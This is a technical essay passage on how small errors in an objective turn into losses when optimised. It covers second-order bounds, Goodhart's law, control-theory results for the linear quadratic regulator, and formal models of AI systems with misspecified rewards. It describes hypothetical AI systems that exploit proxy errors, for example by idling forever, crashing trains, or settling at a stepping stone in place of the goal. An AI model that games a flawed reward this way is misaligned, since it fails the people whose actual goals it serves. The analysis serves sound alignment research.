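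Proposition 7.14 of the paper covers both smooth and discrete choices. For smooth choices with interior optima, it gives, in the notation used here,

loss ≤ Lε²G²/(2μ²),

where L is an upper limit on how sharply U bends. This is looser than ε²G²/(2μ) by a factor of L/μ. Strong concavity first limits the distance moved to εG/μ, and smoothness then limits the loss to ½L times the square of that distance. The first step assumes that the move is along the flattest direction and the second that it is along the most sharply curved one, though no single direction can be both unless L = μ.

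For the two hospitals, L/μ is 100. At ε = 0.1, Yanç's bound is 50, although no tilt of that steepness can cause a loss above 0.5. The bound doesn't apply to logarithmic utility, because the curvature grows without limit as a share approaches zero, so no finite L exists. The proposition is correct, but Yanç needed only to show that the loss is second order, and the tighter bound is better for a numerical estimate.

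The discrete part applies the condition that ruled out jumps between peaks to a list of options. If the gap in true value between the best option and the second best is κ, and every score is wrong by less than κ/2, the best option still scores highest and the loss is zero. In a plan with many decisions, the gap must be large enough at every decision point.

Suppose three options are truly worth 10, 9 and 4, and B = 1. For ε below 0.5, the loss is zero. At ε = 0.5, the option worth 9 can appear as good as the best one, and from there until ε = 3 the loss is at most 1. At ε = 3, the option worth 4 can also appear as good as the best one, for a loss of 6. The largest possible loss therefore rises in steps, equalling 2ε at the start of each step and staying constant until the next.

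This result is stronger than any second-order bound where it applies, but it requires a clear gap between the best option and the next best. When the choices are continuous, some options are arbitrarily close to the best one, so κ is zero and the discrete result gives no guarantee.

### Concave, but not concave enough

Ordinary concavity is not sufficient for a second-order bound. Consider

U = −√(1 + x²), with h = x.

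U is smooth, has a single peak at x = 0, and curves downward everywhere. At the peak its curvature is 1. Further out it approaches a straight line, so the curvature tends to zero and the slope never quite reaches 1. The proxy peaks where x/√(1 + x²) = ε, which gives x_ε = ε/√(1 − ε²) and

loss = 1/√(1 − ε²) − 1.

| ε | Choice x_ε | Quadratic formula, ε²/2 | Exact loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
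| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.125 | 0.155 |
| 0.9 | 2.06 | 0.405 | 1.29 |
| 0.99 | 7.02 | 0.490 | 6.09 |

As ε approaches 1, the loss grows without limit. When ε ≥ 1, the proxy has no maximum, because moving outwards always increases the error term at least as fast as it decreases U. Neither checking U near its peak nor checking that it is concave everywhere would reveal the problem.

Limiting x to between −10 and 10 restores strong concavity, but the curvature at the ends is only about 1/1015, so the quadratic bound becomes roughly 507ε². At ε = 0.1, it allows a loss of about 5, and the height bound, with B = 10, allows 2. The true loss is 0.005. The local threshold derived for small errors gives a much tighter bound of 0.01, because it doesn't depend on the curvature in places the optimiser never reaches.

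### When one decision leads to another

Many AI systems act over a long series of steps and collect a reward at each. If each reward is off by at most ε, the total value of any policy is off by at most ε/(1 − γ), as in Xu's analysis of reinforcement learning. Here γ, the discount factor, is again the weight on each step relative to the one before.

The argument for the height bound now applies to whole policies instead of single options, and the loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ). In general there is no ε² version, because a policy's expected reward has no curvature. It is a weighted sum of the rewards the policy might collect, with weights that depend on how often the policy takes each action in each situation.

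*Bounding Goodhart's Law* (2018), an online post by Langlois, bounds the loss in average reward per step by 2ε. The two results differ only in their units. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the total loss can be as large as 2, out of an available total of 100 if every step offers a reward of up to 1.

When true rewards are rare, a small error in the reward at each step can make a system lose all the value it could have achieved. Suppose a system can finish a job worth 1 and then receive nothing more, or it can idle forever at no true value. If the proxy gives 0.011 for each step of idling, then with a discount factor of 0.99 idling is worth 1.1 in total. That is more than the reward for finishing the job, so the system never finishes it.

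Langlois also splits the loss into three parts: how much the proxy underrates the best policy, how far the system falls short of the highest proxy score, and how much the proxy overrates the policy the system follows. If each part is at most ε, the loss is at most 3ε. Errors in situations that neither policy encounters don't affect this bound. The best policy can also be replaced in the comparison by what a person would do, and the guarantee is then that the system does at most slightly worse than the person.

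The size of the bound depends on what exactly is slightly wrong. Some systems estimate the long-run value of every action and take the one with the highest estimate at each step. If those estimates are off by up to η_t at step t, the corresponding bound in Yanç is

loss ≤ 2(η₀ + γη₁ + γ²η₂ + ...).

With γ = 0.99 and the same η at every step, the loss over a long sequence can be up to 200η. An error of 0.01 in each reward can cause an error of 1 in a long-run value, so η = 1 and the bound is 200. Comparing whole policies instead gives a bound of 2. The bound of 2 is the right one for a system that correctly maximises a slightly wrong reward, but it doesn't cover a system that also makes mistakes about long-run value.

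Nor does it cover a system with mistaken beliefs about what its actions will lead to. One comment on *Bounding Goodhart's Law* points out that the result assumes a correct model of the environment, and that nobody is trying to exploit the proxy. *Dual-Frontier* puts a number on the first problem. Over H steps with rewards between 0 and R, a policy's total value is wrong by at most

Hε_r + ½H(H − 1)Rε_p,

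where ε_r is the error in each reward and ε_p is the largest error in the probability of any event at the next step. The second term grows with the square of H because a mistaken prediction early on can affect all the later rewards. With H = 100, R = 1 and both errors equal to 0.001, the reward errors contribute 0.1 and the prediction errors contribute 4.95. Doubling the sum gives a limit of about 10 on the loss, out of at most 100. Nearly all of it comes from the system's model of the world and not from its objective.

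### Generalisation, not approximation

If a proxy is within ε of the true utility at every option, maximising it gives up at most 2ε of true utility. A disaster therefore requires a proxy that is badly wrong for at least one option. John Wentworth, who works on the theory of AI alignment, has used this height bound to argue that Goodhart problems, in which a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target, are problems of generalisation rather than approximation.

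His examples fit this description. The British offered a bounty for dead snakes, and people began farming snakes. Soviet planners rewarded factories for the number of nails they made, and the factories made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. Each measure worked tolerably under the old conditions but had almost nothing to do with the goal once people responded to it, so neither was just a slightly inaccurate version of what people wanted.

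Wentworth's argument gives considerable support to the view that small errors are harmless. The bound 2εB doesn't weaken as the optimiser gets better at searching a given set of options, so greater intelligence can't turn a uniformly tiny error into a catastrophe. The bound also helps diagnose failures. If an optimiser that reaches the highest proxy score loses 10, the proxy must have been wrong by at least 5 about either the option the optimiser chose or the one it should have chosen.

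The argument concerns the value of whole outcomes, though, and developers often specify rewards for single steps. The system that potters forever has a reward function that is nearly right in every situation, including unfamiliar ones, and its error becomes large only when added up over time. One can still call the total value a bad approximation, but testing the reward in new situations would not have exposed the fault. Losses can also be serious without being catastrophic, since optimising a proxy that is wrong by up to 5% of what is at stake can lose 10% of it without any failure of generalisation.

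A proxy can also look close to the true reward without being within ε of it everywhere. Langlois considers a true reward of 1 at s = 1 and zero everywhere else. A proxy that puts the reward at s = 0.999 instead looks almost identical on a graph, but it is wrong by 1 at two points, and maximising it earns a true reward of zero. Another proxy gives 0.999 at s = 1, 0.001 at s = 0.999 and −10 at s = 2. Its largest error is ten times as big, but the optimiser still chooses s = 1 and loses nothing, because that error only makes a worthless option look worse. Langlois concludes that assigning value to the wrong things is bad, but that assigning somewhat wrong amounts to the right things is not too bad.

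Wentworth's argument leaves open how anyone could know that a proxy is close at options nobody has examined. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this difficulty for reward models, which learn to predict which of two responses people will prefer. Developers test a reward model on responses from one source, but the system they train with it produces its own responses, and there may be little data on responses like these. A reward model that does well in testing can therefore do badly on the new responses.

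A proxy can also be useful without being close everywhere. In a discussion titled *on the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, one participant, who had proved theorems on the subject with Drake Thomas, replied that it matters how common extreme values are. Suppose a million options each have a true value and an error, drawn independently from the same bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The best option is worth about 4.9 on average. The largest error is about the same size, so the height bound allows a loss of nearly 10. But the option with the highest proxy score is worth about 3.4 on average, so the expected loss is about 1.5.

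This depends on the errors being no more prone to extremes than the true values. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), as the errors become more extreme relative to the true goal, selecting harder for the proxy at first stops helping (weak Goodhart) and, with still more extreme errors, makes the expected result worse (strong Goodhart).

The bell-curve calculation also assumes that error and true value are independent. Another participant in the same discussion objected that they often aren't in the classic cases, and the first agreed that this assumption was probably the biggest weakness of the published result. The assumption clearly fails in the snake example. Farming is a cheap way to produce many dead snakes, so the options with the highest bounties are also the ones where the bounty is most misleading.

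## What does a second-order guarantee look like with every constant written out?

The bound ε²G²/(2μ) for strongly concave objectives is short, but people rarely know μ and G for a problem they care about. Control theorists have proved second-order guarantees for the linear quadratic regulator, using quantities that an engineer can calculate. The linear quadratic regulator is the standard textbook problem of steering a system at the lowest cost, and it covers a family of practical problems.

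### Steering with an imperfect model

Suppose an engineer is designing an autopilot to keep a ship on course. Let x_t be the ship's deviation at step t, u_t the autopilot's correction, and w_t a random push from wind and waves. The deviation changes according to

x_{t+1} = a x_t + b u_t + w_t.

If a is 1.05, a deviation grows by 5% per step until something corrects it. The cost at each step is qx_t² + ru_t², which penalises deviation and effort, and the engineer wants the lowest average cost over an endless voyage. With many variables, x and u become lists of numbers, and matrices A, B, Q and R replace a, b, q and r.

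An engineer who knows all four matrices can calculate the best controller exactly, and it has the form u_t = Kx_t with a fixed matrix K. The calculation also produces a matrix P, the solution of the Riccati equation. Starting with deviation x adds xᵀPx to the future cost. If the random pushes are independent with variance 1, the lowest possible average cost is the sum of P's diagonal entries. The norm ‖P‖ is the largest extra cost that a deviation of length 1 can cause, so it is large for systems that are hard to steer.

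In practice, engineers estimate A and B from experiments. The simplest method, certainty equivalence, treats the estimate as the truth and calculates K from it. We call the result the plain controller. Q and R, which define the objective, are usually correct, so the error is mostly in the model of the system. But the engineer is still optimising a proxy, because she chooses the K that minimises the cost her model predicts rather than the cost on the real ship.

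Unlike the planner's budgets, some controllers K have infinite average cost, because they let deviations grow without limit. Control theorists call a system with such a controller unstable.

*Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives a one-variable example with a = 1.05, b = 1, q = 1 and r = 1000. The best controller removes about 11% of the deviation at each step, for an average cost of 112.4. Suppose the engineer knows everything except a, which she underestimates. The table gives her loss as a percentage of the optimal cost.

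| Estimate of a | Error | Quadratic formula | Exact loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 0.01 | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| 1.03 | 0.02 | 11% | 26% |
| 1.02 | 0.03 | 25% | 193% |
| 1.01 | 0.04 | 45% | infinite |

She believes that deviations grow slowly, so she corrects them too gently. With an estimate of 1.01, her controller removes only 4.2% of the deviation per step, while the deviation grows by 5%. The system becomes unstable once she underestimates a by more than about 0.034, and the quadratic formula, calculated at the best controller, does not show this. Overestimating a by 0.04 does much less harm, raising the cost by 21%.

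### The price of a faster rate

Dean, Mania and colleagues proposed a more cautious method in *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2017). The engineer sets a limit on how wrong her estimates could be, then looks for a controller that stabilises every system within that limit. They proved that the loss from this robust controller is at most proportional to the error ε, if ε is small enough.

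Two years later, *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Mania, Tu and Recht, 2019) proved that the plain controller does better as ε approaches zero. Its loss is O(ε²), whereas the bound for the robust controller was O(ε). This result alone doesn't show that caution is a waste of effort.

Mania and colleagues drew a different conclusion because they also compared the constants. Let Γ be one plus the largest of the norms of A, B, P and K. Their bound for the plain controller contains Γ¹⁵, while the leading term for the robust one contains Γ². If Γ is 3, these factors are about 14 million and 9. If we ignore the other factors, the second-order bound is smaller only when ε is below 1/3¹³, or about 0.0000006.

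The second-order bound also covers a smaller range of errors. Mania and colleagues wrote that "there is a price to pay for obtaining a fast rate", and that robustness matters when uncertainty is moderate. Their main bound includes a universal constant that they write only as O(1), although an intermediate theorem has an explicit 200 in its place.

They also showed that no single constant and threshold can work for every system. Suppose a = 1 and the rudder has a tiny effect, b = ε. If an engineer estimates b as zero, her error is only ε, but in her model the rudder does nothing and no controller can stabilise the ship. This can happen however small ε is, so the threshold must depend on the system.

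### One quantity that fixes both numbers

Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, proved a guarantee in which both the constant and the range depend only on ‖P‖. Their Theorem 3 states that the plain controller's loss satisfies

loss ≤ 142‖P‖⁸ε² whenever ε ≤ 1/(54‖P‖⁵).

This guaranteed bound assumes units in which R is the identity matrix, Q is at least the identity, and the random pushes have variance 1. In these units, ‖P‖ is at least 1.

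| ‖P‖ | Largest error covered | Constant, 142‖P‖⁸ | Bound at the largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.019 | 142 | 0.049 |
| 2 | 0.0006 | 36,352 | 0.012 |
| 10 | 0.0000002 | 14 billion | 0.0005 |

The first row, ‖P‖ = 1, is the easiest possible case. It requires A to be zero, so every deviation vanishes after one step and the best controller does nothing. Even then, the guarantee covers only errors up to about 2%. With one variable and b = q = r = 1, ‖P‖ is 2 when uncontrolled deviations grow by 22% per step, and 10 when they roughly triple.

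The bound is always small within its range, since it equals 0.049/‖P‖² at the largest permitted error. Getting the error into that range is the hard part. Doubling ‖P‖ divides the range by 32 and multiplies the constant by 256.

The theorem uses two measures of error, and the difference between them matters in large systems. The condition on the range uses the operator norm, which is the greatest length that the error matrix can give a vector of length 1. The bound on the loss uses the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared errors in all the entries. For a system with n variables, the squared Frobenius norm can be n times the squared operator norm. An error whose operator norm is at the edge of the range could therefore make the bound n times larger than the one in the last column.

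The engineer doesn't know ‖P‖ for the real system, so she can't check the theorem's condition directly. Simchowitz and Foster therefore prove a version whose condition she can check using her estimate and an upper limit on its error.

### How loose are these bounds?

An error beyond a proven threshold may still do little harm. A defender of the second-order argument can therefore reasonably reply that the guaranteed range is tiny because guarantees are hard to prove, not because small errors are dangerous.

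The one-variable example supports this reply. Its ‖P‖ is about 112, so the theorem covers errors only up to roughly 10⁻¹². (Fujinami and colleagues, who use slightly different constants, get 2 × 10⁻¹³.) The plain controller actually tolerates an underestimate of 0.034, which is over ten billion times as large. The theorem's constant is also far larger than necessary. It is nearly 4 × 10¹⁸, while the true loss for very small errors is about 31,000ε².

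For the same example, the condition that Dean and colleagues impose on the robust controller allows errors up to about 0.01, much closer to the size an engineer might have. That guarantee is also loose, because at an error of 0.01 its leading term allows a loss of nearly twice the optimal cost, while even the plain controller loses only 3.9%.

Later work also shows that the guarantees depend heavily on the method of proof. Mania and colleagues give two bounds on the error in P for the same system, in which one of two controls has a weak effect of size β. One bound grows like 1/β⁴ and the other like 1/β³. With β = 0.01 they differ by a factor of 100, and squaring them to bound the loss raises that to 10,000. Fujinami and colleagues have since proved a second-order rate for a somewhat different robust controller, so a cautious controller need not be limited to the O(ε) rate in the earlier comparison.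 They describe their requirements on the amount of data as "sufficient but not necessary".

In the one-variable example, a tighter proof could raise the guaranteed threshold, but not above 0.04, because an error of that size causes an infinite loss. The true threshold is far above the guaranteed one, but still small enough that an ordinary estimation error could exceed it.

Experiments by Dean and colleagues illustrate the same point with a system of three linked variables, each of which would grow by 1% per step on its own. The researchers estimated the system from short trial runs of six steps each, designed controllers from the estimates, and repeated the procedure 100 times. With 60 trial runs, the plain controller stabilised the true system in roughly 80 of the 100 repetitions, and in those it often outperformed the robust controllers. In the other 20 or so, the average cost was infinite,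 so the average loss over all 100 was infinite too, however small the loss in the successful cases.

In units that satisfy Simchowitz and Foster's assumptions, ‖P‖ for this system is about 65, so their guarantee covers errors up to about 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹. Estimation errors typically shrink like one over the square root of the number of trials, so an engineer whose estimate was off by 0.01 would need about 4 × 10¹⁷ times as much data to reach the guaranteed range. The errors in the 80 successes were far outside that range, so no one could have used the theorem to tell them from the 20 failures.

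The plain method also fails without warning. The engineer gets a controller that looks fine because it stabilises the system in her model. The robust method at least returns no solution when the uncertainty is too great. Dean and colleagues mention separate tests she could run on a plain controller, and passing one would be better evidence of safety than the exponent in O(ε²).

Fujinami and colleagues ran the same three-variable system with 500 random seeds. The robust controller and a third kind, which minimises the average cost over many plausible systems, both needed fewer experiments to stabilise it than the plain controller did. With more data, the plain and averaging controllers improved faster than the robust one. So the O(ε²) result does describe how the plain controller behaves, but only once there is enough data.

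A cautious controller can also have a high cost. In the one-variable example, Fujinami and colleagues point out that a controller designed for a = 1.8 stabilises every system with a between 0.3 and 1.8. On the true system, where a is 1.05, its cost is about 14 times the optimum. An engineer with a good estimate of a would be foolish to use it, but if she can't rule out instability, that is much better than an infinite cost.

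### A threshold that really does shrink

For some systems, the permitted error is small regardless of the method of proof. *On the Hardness of Learning to Stabilize Linear Systems* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) constructs a chain of n variables. A correction enters at one end and takes n steps to reach the variable at the other end, which meanwhile is multiplied by r at every step. Each link passes on v times what it receives.

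Now suppose that the correction also has a small direct effect, of size m, on the last variable, and that the engineer's model omits this shortcut. Zeng and colleagues derive a condition that m must meet if a controller designed for the model is to stabilise the real system. It implies that

m < (2v/(r − 1))ⁿ.

With r = 3.2 and v = 1.01, m must be below 0.43 for a chain of 10 variables and below 0.0002 for a chain of 100. This is a necessary condition, so a better proof can't relax it. If m is larger, every controller that works on the model fails on the real system.

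Zeng and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of observations any method needs to learn to stabilise these systems grows exponentially with n. For the same r and v, going from 10 variables to 100 multiplies their lower limit by nearly five million. They also tested the plain controller on such chains, where the only unknown number was the direct effect. They call this system "trivially easy to identify", but the data needed for a 90% success rate still grew exponentially with the length of the chain.

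These chains are extreme. Few engineers would try to control something that more than triples at every step with a 100-step delay, and the result doesn't imply that typical systems get harder nearly this fast. But it does rule out a general guarantee that errors below some fixed threshold will be harmless for systems of every size.

### When the cost is wrong as well

All of these results assume that the engineer has the right Q and R. An error in Q or R is closer to the planner's problem than an error in A or B. It is also milder in one respect, because if the model is correct and the engineer puts some positive weight on every kind of deviation and effort, her controller always stabilises the system.

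In the one-variable example, suppose she knows a but gives deviations too little weight. Even as that weight approaches zero, her loss never exceeds 0.8% of the optimal cost, because almost all of the best controller's effort goes into keeping the system stable, and any positive weight still requires that effort. But if she omits deviations entirely, so that their weight is exactly zero, doing nothing minimizes her objective. Deviations then grow without bound and the true loss is infinite.

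Newton, Balzano and Seiler (2026), in *A Frequency Domain Approach to Bounding Riccati Equation Perturbations*, allow for errors in the cost of deviations as well as in A and B. They write Q as CᵀC and let A, B and C each be wrong by up to ε. Their assumptions exclude the case of zero weight by requiring, roughly, that any deviation which grows on its own must show up in the cost. They then prove that

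‖P₂ − P₁‖ ≤ (2√(‖P₁‖ + 1) + εf₀)εf₀ whenever ε < ε₀,

where P₁ and P₂ are the matrices for the two versions of the problem. They give a complete formula for f₀, using properties of the first version only. In the one-variable example, f₀ is about 66,000, so the bound starts out at about 1.4 million times ε. The true change in P is about 2,200 times ε, even when all three errors push the same way.

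The range is less explicit than the constant. ε₀ is the smaller of two numbers. One has a formula, and equals about 0.0096 in the example. For the other, Newton and colleagues prove only that a suitable positive number exists. They say that an expression for ε₀ can be given, but that it is "omitted for space". The published theorem therefore guarantees a limit on the change in P when the error is small enough, but an engineer can't use it to check whether her own error is.

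The theorem also bounds the change in P rather than the welfare loss. P determines the lowest cost achievable in each version of the problem, and that cost usually changes in proportion to ε, as the top proxy score did for the planner. A further step, such as the one in Mania and colleagues' first theorem, turns a first-order bound on the change in P into a second-order bound on the loss.

A designer with several goals may be unsure how to weight them. Jadbabaie, Shah and Sinclair (2024), in *Multi-Objective LQR with Linear Scalarization*, study regulators that minimise a weighted sum of several costs, such as a pendulum's distance from upright and its acceleration. They prove that if the weights are off by at most ε in total, each cost changes by O(ε). The exponent is 1 because the controller minimises the weighted sum and not any one of the costs in it. A firm's small pricing mistake can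 have a first-order effect on society for the same reason.

Jadbabaie and colleagues' constant contains Γ²⁹ and their range contains 1/Γ¹⁷, where Γ is now an upper limit on a longer list of quantities. Γ is at least 2, and at Γ = 2 these factors are about 537 million and 1/131,072. They say that this dependence on Γ is "unlikely to be tight", and they leave a universal constant unstated in both the bound and the range.

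## Are errors in an AI system's objective small in the sense these bounds need?

The bounds for finite errors require either that the error be small at every option the optimiser might choose, or that the error be nowhere steep and the true objective curve downward everywhere. The quadratic formula requires a smooth peak and an error below some threshold. Several formal models of AI systems with faulty objectives each break at least one of these conditions.

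### An attribute with no weight

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, imagine a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but each one uses up limited resources. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

Their first theorem is that if the robot's optimisation settles on some state, every attribute omitted from its objective is at its lowest possible value there. Otherwise the robot could raise its score by lowering an omitted attribute slightly and using the freed resources to increase an attribute in its objective.

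Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. If no attribute can fall below zero, the best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. But diversity and well-being are hard to measure, so the designers leave them out of the robot's objective. The robot then chooses about 7.1 of each of the first two attributes and none of the others, for a total of 14.1. If the site had started with 3, 3, 6 and 6, a total of 18, using the robot would have lowered true utility.

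Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example with two attributes, happiness x and beauty y. True utility is x + y, and resources limit the world to states where 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best state has about 3.32 of each attribute and a true utility of 6.64. An optimiser that counts only happiness pushes beauty to its floor. If the floor is zero, the loss in true utility is 2.4. If the floor is −10, the optimiser gives up ten more units of beauty to gain 0.07 units of happiness, and the loss is 12.3. If the floor is −100, the loss is 102.

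In this example we can also give beauty some weight, but too little. Suppose the proxy is x + (1 − ε)y and beauty has no floor. Then

loss = log₂(1 + ε²/(4(1 − ε))),

which is about 0.36ε² when ε is small.

| Missing share of beauty's weight, ε | Quadratic formula | Exact loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0036 | 0.0040 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.29 | 1.6 |
| 0.99 | 0.35 | 4.7 |
| 1 | 0.36 | unlimited |

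The last row covers omitted attributes. Designers who remember 999 of 1,000 attributes still make a 100% error on the one they forget.

The error here is −y. Its slope is only 1, so steepness isn't the problem, but the height bound fails because −y has no upper limit if beauty can fall forever. The bound for strongly concave objectives also fails, because x + y has no curvature. The best state isn't an interior optimum, since more of either attribute would always be better. The quadratic formula works for small ε only because the resource limit is a smooth curve and true utility has a smooth peak along it.

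Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives the exact condition for unlimited losses. For every utility level u, the set of states that meet the cost constraint and are worth at least u must be compact when the floors are ignored. Roughly, this means that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that either violates the constraint or is worth less than u. When the condition holds, optimizing any proxy that omits an attribute will eventually bring utility down to u or below, provided the omitted attribute's floor is low enough. It is sufficient that utility and cost are both sums over the attributes, that the cost of an extra unit never falls below some positive amount, and that the utility an attribute adds per unit of cost falls towards zero as the attribute grows.

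Neth objects that this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the floors may not be low. If happiness and beauty both start at 2 and neither can go below zero, optimising for happiness alone raises true utility from 4 to 4.25. It is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit. For example, mapping x + y onto a scale from 0 to 1 with an S-shaped curve leaves the best state and the optimiser's choice unchanged, but the condition no longer holds.

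He proposes two replacements. Minimal Balance requires that some omitted attribute is above its floor in every best state, which guarantees that the proxy's choice is not the best one. Actual Balance requires that some omitted attribute is above its floor today, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's. It guarantees that optimising the proxy eventually does harm. The website satisfies Actual Balance because with no diversity the best possible total is 17.3, less than the 18 it started with.

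These conditions are more plausible than compactness, but they depend only on how the true objective ranks states, which doesn't determine how large the loss is. On the squashed scale, the loss of 2.4 becomes 0.013, and the loss of 12.3 becomes 0.995, a nearly total loss.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a more encouraging result. If the robot wastes no resources and its objective includes the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of cost, then every gain in the proxy is a gain in true utility within some neighbourhood of the starting state. This is because the benefit is proportional to the distance moved and the possible harm is proportional to its square, so the benefit is larger at short distances. As with an O(ε²) claim, the theorem does not give the size of the neighbourhood. A person could keep replacing the proxy before the robot leaves it, but Neth points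 out that choosing the right attributes each time requires measuring all of them, and people use proxies because they can't do that.

### A proxy that is right almost everywhere

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* analyses three tests that developers might use to check for a faulty objective before they deploy a system. It calls a proxy catastrophic if optimising it more and more powerfully drives true value down to its lowest possible level, whatever the method of optimisation.

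In the first test, the world has a finite number of states, each with a true value from 0 to 1, and a proxy passes if it is wrong about no more than a given fraction of them. If no state has a true value of 1, a catastrophic proxy can pass a test that allows even one mistake. For example, an AI system that controls two railway switches can choose among four states. Letting both trains go straight on is worth 0.9, diverting one of them is worth 0.7 or 0.4, and diverting both causes a crash worth 0. A proxy that is right about the first three states but values the crash at 1 makes the system choose the crash. With 20 switches there are about a million states, and a proxy could be right about all but one of them and still make the system choose a crash.

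The test is easier to make safe if people do consider some states perfect, because a catastrophic proxy then has to undervalue every perfect state as well as overvalue the worst one.

The second test applies to a continuous world, such as one described by the positions of many atoms. Testers sample states at random, and the proxy passes if it is unlikely to differ from the true value by more than some tolerance. However strict the test, a catastrophic proxy can pass it. One such proxy is the true value function with its extremes trimmed by less than the tolerance and a spike added that rises to 1 at the worst possible state. The proof also adds a downward spike elsewhere, so that the proxy still covers the whole range from 0 to 1. If the upward spike is thin enough, random samples will almost never land on it, but an optimiser that maximises the proxy will choose the worst state, where the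 spike peaks.

The height bound needs a limit on the proxy's largest error, but both tests limit only how often the proxy is wrong. At the worst state the error equals the whole scale, even if the average error is close to zero.

A limit on the error's slope would exclude some of these proxies. In one dimension, a spike in the middle of the range, covering 0.1% of it, must have a slope of about 2,000. With many dimensions, a wide hump can fill an even smaller share of the space. In a 100-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, a ball of radius 0.5 fills about 2 × 10⁻⁷⁰ of the volume. A hump of that radius has a slope of only about 2, but testers who sample uniformly will almost certainly never find it.

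A network's uniform error, meaning its largest error anywhere, can also be much bigger than its average error when nobody designed the network to be deceptive. Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, trained a neural network to copy a wiggly curve from 1,000 sample points. Its average error was 0.0028 and its largest error was 0.19, nearly 70 times as much. If the curve were a true objective and the network a proxy, the height bound would allow a loss of up to 0.38. Someone who put the average error into the same formula would expect a loss of at most 0.0056.

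They also proved that uniform accuracy can require more data than anyone could collect. Suppose all we know about a function is that some network with 15 inputs and seven layers of up to 45 units can compute it, with no coefficient larger than 2. To guarantee an error below about 0.001 at every input, any learning method needs at least 10¹⁶⁰ samples, even if it chooses them cleverly. That is far more than the number of atoms in the universe. For a small average error, the number of samples only has to grow polynomially with the number of inputs.

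The theorem covers the hardest function such a network can compute, but extra knowledge about the function can make the problem easy. For example, a polynomial in one variable of degree below m can be determined exactly from only m samples. Nobody knows how much structure of this kind human values have.

The Dovetail researchers who devised the three tests accept that limiting the largest gap between proxy and true value would exclude the worst proxies, but they doubt that anyone could enforce the limit, because a change in one tiny region can alter the largest gap completely. They also stress that their theorems show only that catastrophic proxies exist, and they call the spiked proxy "not particularly natural". Estimating how likely a catastrophic proxy is would require a probability for each proxy that training might produce. If simpler functions are given higher probabilities, which is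 an obvious choice, the estimate can be almost anything, depending on the language used to measure simplicity.

Training is very unlikely to put a large, isolated error exactly on the worst possible outcome. But an optimiser can do damage by choosing any bad option that the proxy overrates enough, and results from Berner and colleagues' network suggest that isolated large errors are common. Together, the two results make a moderate loss quite plausible, but they are much weaker evidence for a catastrophe.

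A low average error does give some protection if the system is not a maximiser. A quantilizer picks at random from the options with the highest proxy scores, for example the top 1%. If the proxy is badly wrong about one option in a million, this quantilizer has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking such an option on each try, whereas a maximiser may pick one every time.

### The right attributes at the wrong exchange rates

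The third test in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* requires the proxy's score to rise with every attribute that people value, but allows the proxy to trade one attribute for another at the wrong rate. Neth mentions that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model leaves out proxies like this.

Such a proxy always leads to the efficient frontier, the set of states where no attribute can increase unless another decreases, but it may lead to any point on it. The theorem is that, when the attributes are bounded, a proxy that passes this test can lower true value to a given level exactly when some point on the frontier is that bad.

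The paper's example is an AI system that runs a restaurant and values both the number of meals served, m, and customer satisfaction, q. Suppose that the feasible combinations satisfy m² + q² ≤ 1 and that true value is m + q. The best choice is then about 0.71 of each, for a value of 1.41. Optimizing a proxy that gives satisfaction 10% too little weight loses only 0.002, which is consistent with the second-order argument. Suppose instead that the proxy is m + ½q³, which always rises with satisfaction but hardly at all when satisfaction is low. It peaks at m = 1 and q = 0, where the restaurant serves as many meals as it can and customer satisfaction is zero. That choice loses 29% of the value, and it would lose nearly all of it if the owners thought a restaurant with no satisfied customers was almost worthless.

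The premise of a small uniform error fails again, because the test restricts only the direction in which each attribute moves the score. How much this matters depends on the frontier. If all of its points are nearly as good as the best one, no proxy of this type can do much harm. True value can fall to its absolute minimum only if some point on the frontier is so bad that no feasible state is worse in every respect, and the paper concedes that this is not very natural.

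### A small reward for a stepping stone

In the models so far, the error was obviously large somewhere, but it looks slight in the example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, where a system gets stuck at a stepping stone towards its goal.

The system starts in an ordinary state with a reward of 0. At each step it can try to reach the stepping stone, and it succeeds with probability p. The stepping stone has a reward of −1. From there the system can either stay put or go on to the goal, which has a reward of M, and then return to the ordinary state. The best policy is to keep going for the goal, which earns an average of

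p(M − 1)/(1 + 2p)

per step. With M = 1,000 and p = 0.01, that is about 9.8.

Now suppose the proxy gives the stepping stone a reward of 10 instead of −1 and is right about everything else. Under the proxy, staying at the stepping stone earns 10 per step, while going for the goal earns 9.9. The system therefore stays and gets a true reward of −1 per step forever, which is the worst possible average and a loss of 10.8 per step.

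The error at the stepping stone is 11, or 1.1% of the reward for reaching the goal. But the system can reach the goal only about once in a hundred steps, so the error is larger than the highest average reward per step it could earn. The height bound still holds: overrating one state by 11 can lower the average reward by at most 11 per step, and this error lowers it by nearly that much.

The paper describes the error as a mixture in which the proxy gives weight 1 − β to the true reward and weight β to each state's long-run value, which includes the rewards the state is likely to lead to. The stepping stone's reward is −1, but its long-run value is 979 higher than the ordinary state's because the goal is one step away. With these numbers, the system gets stuck once β exceeds about 0.011.

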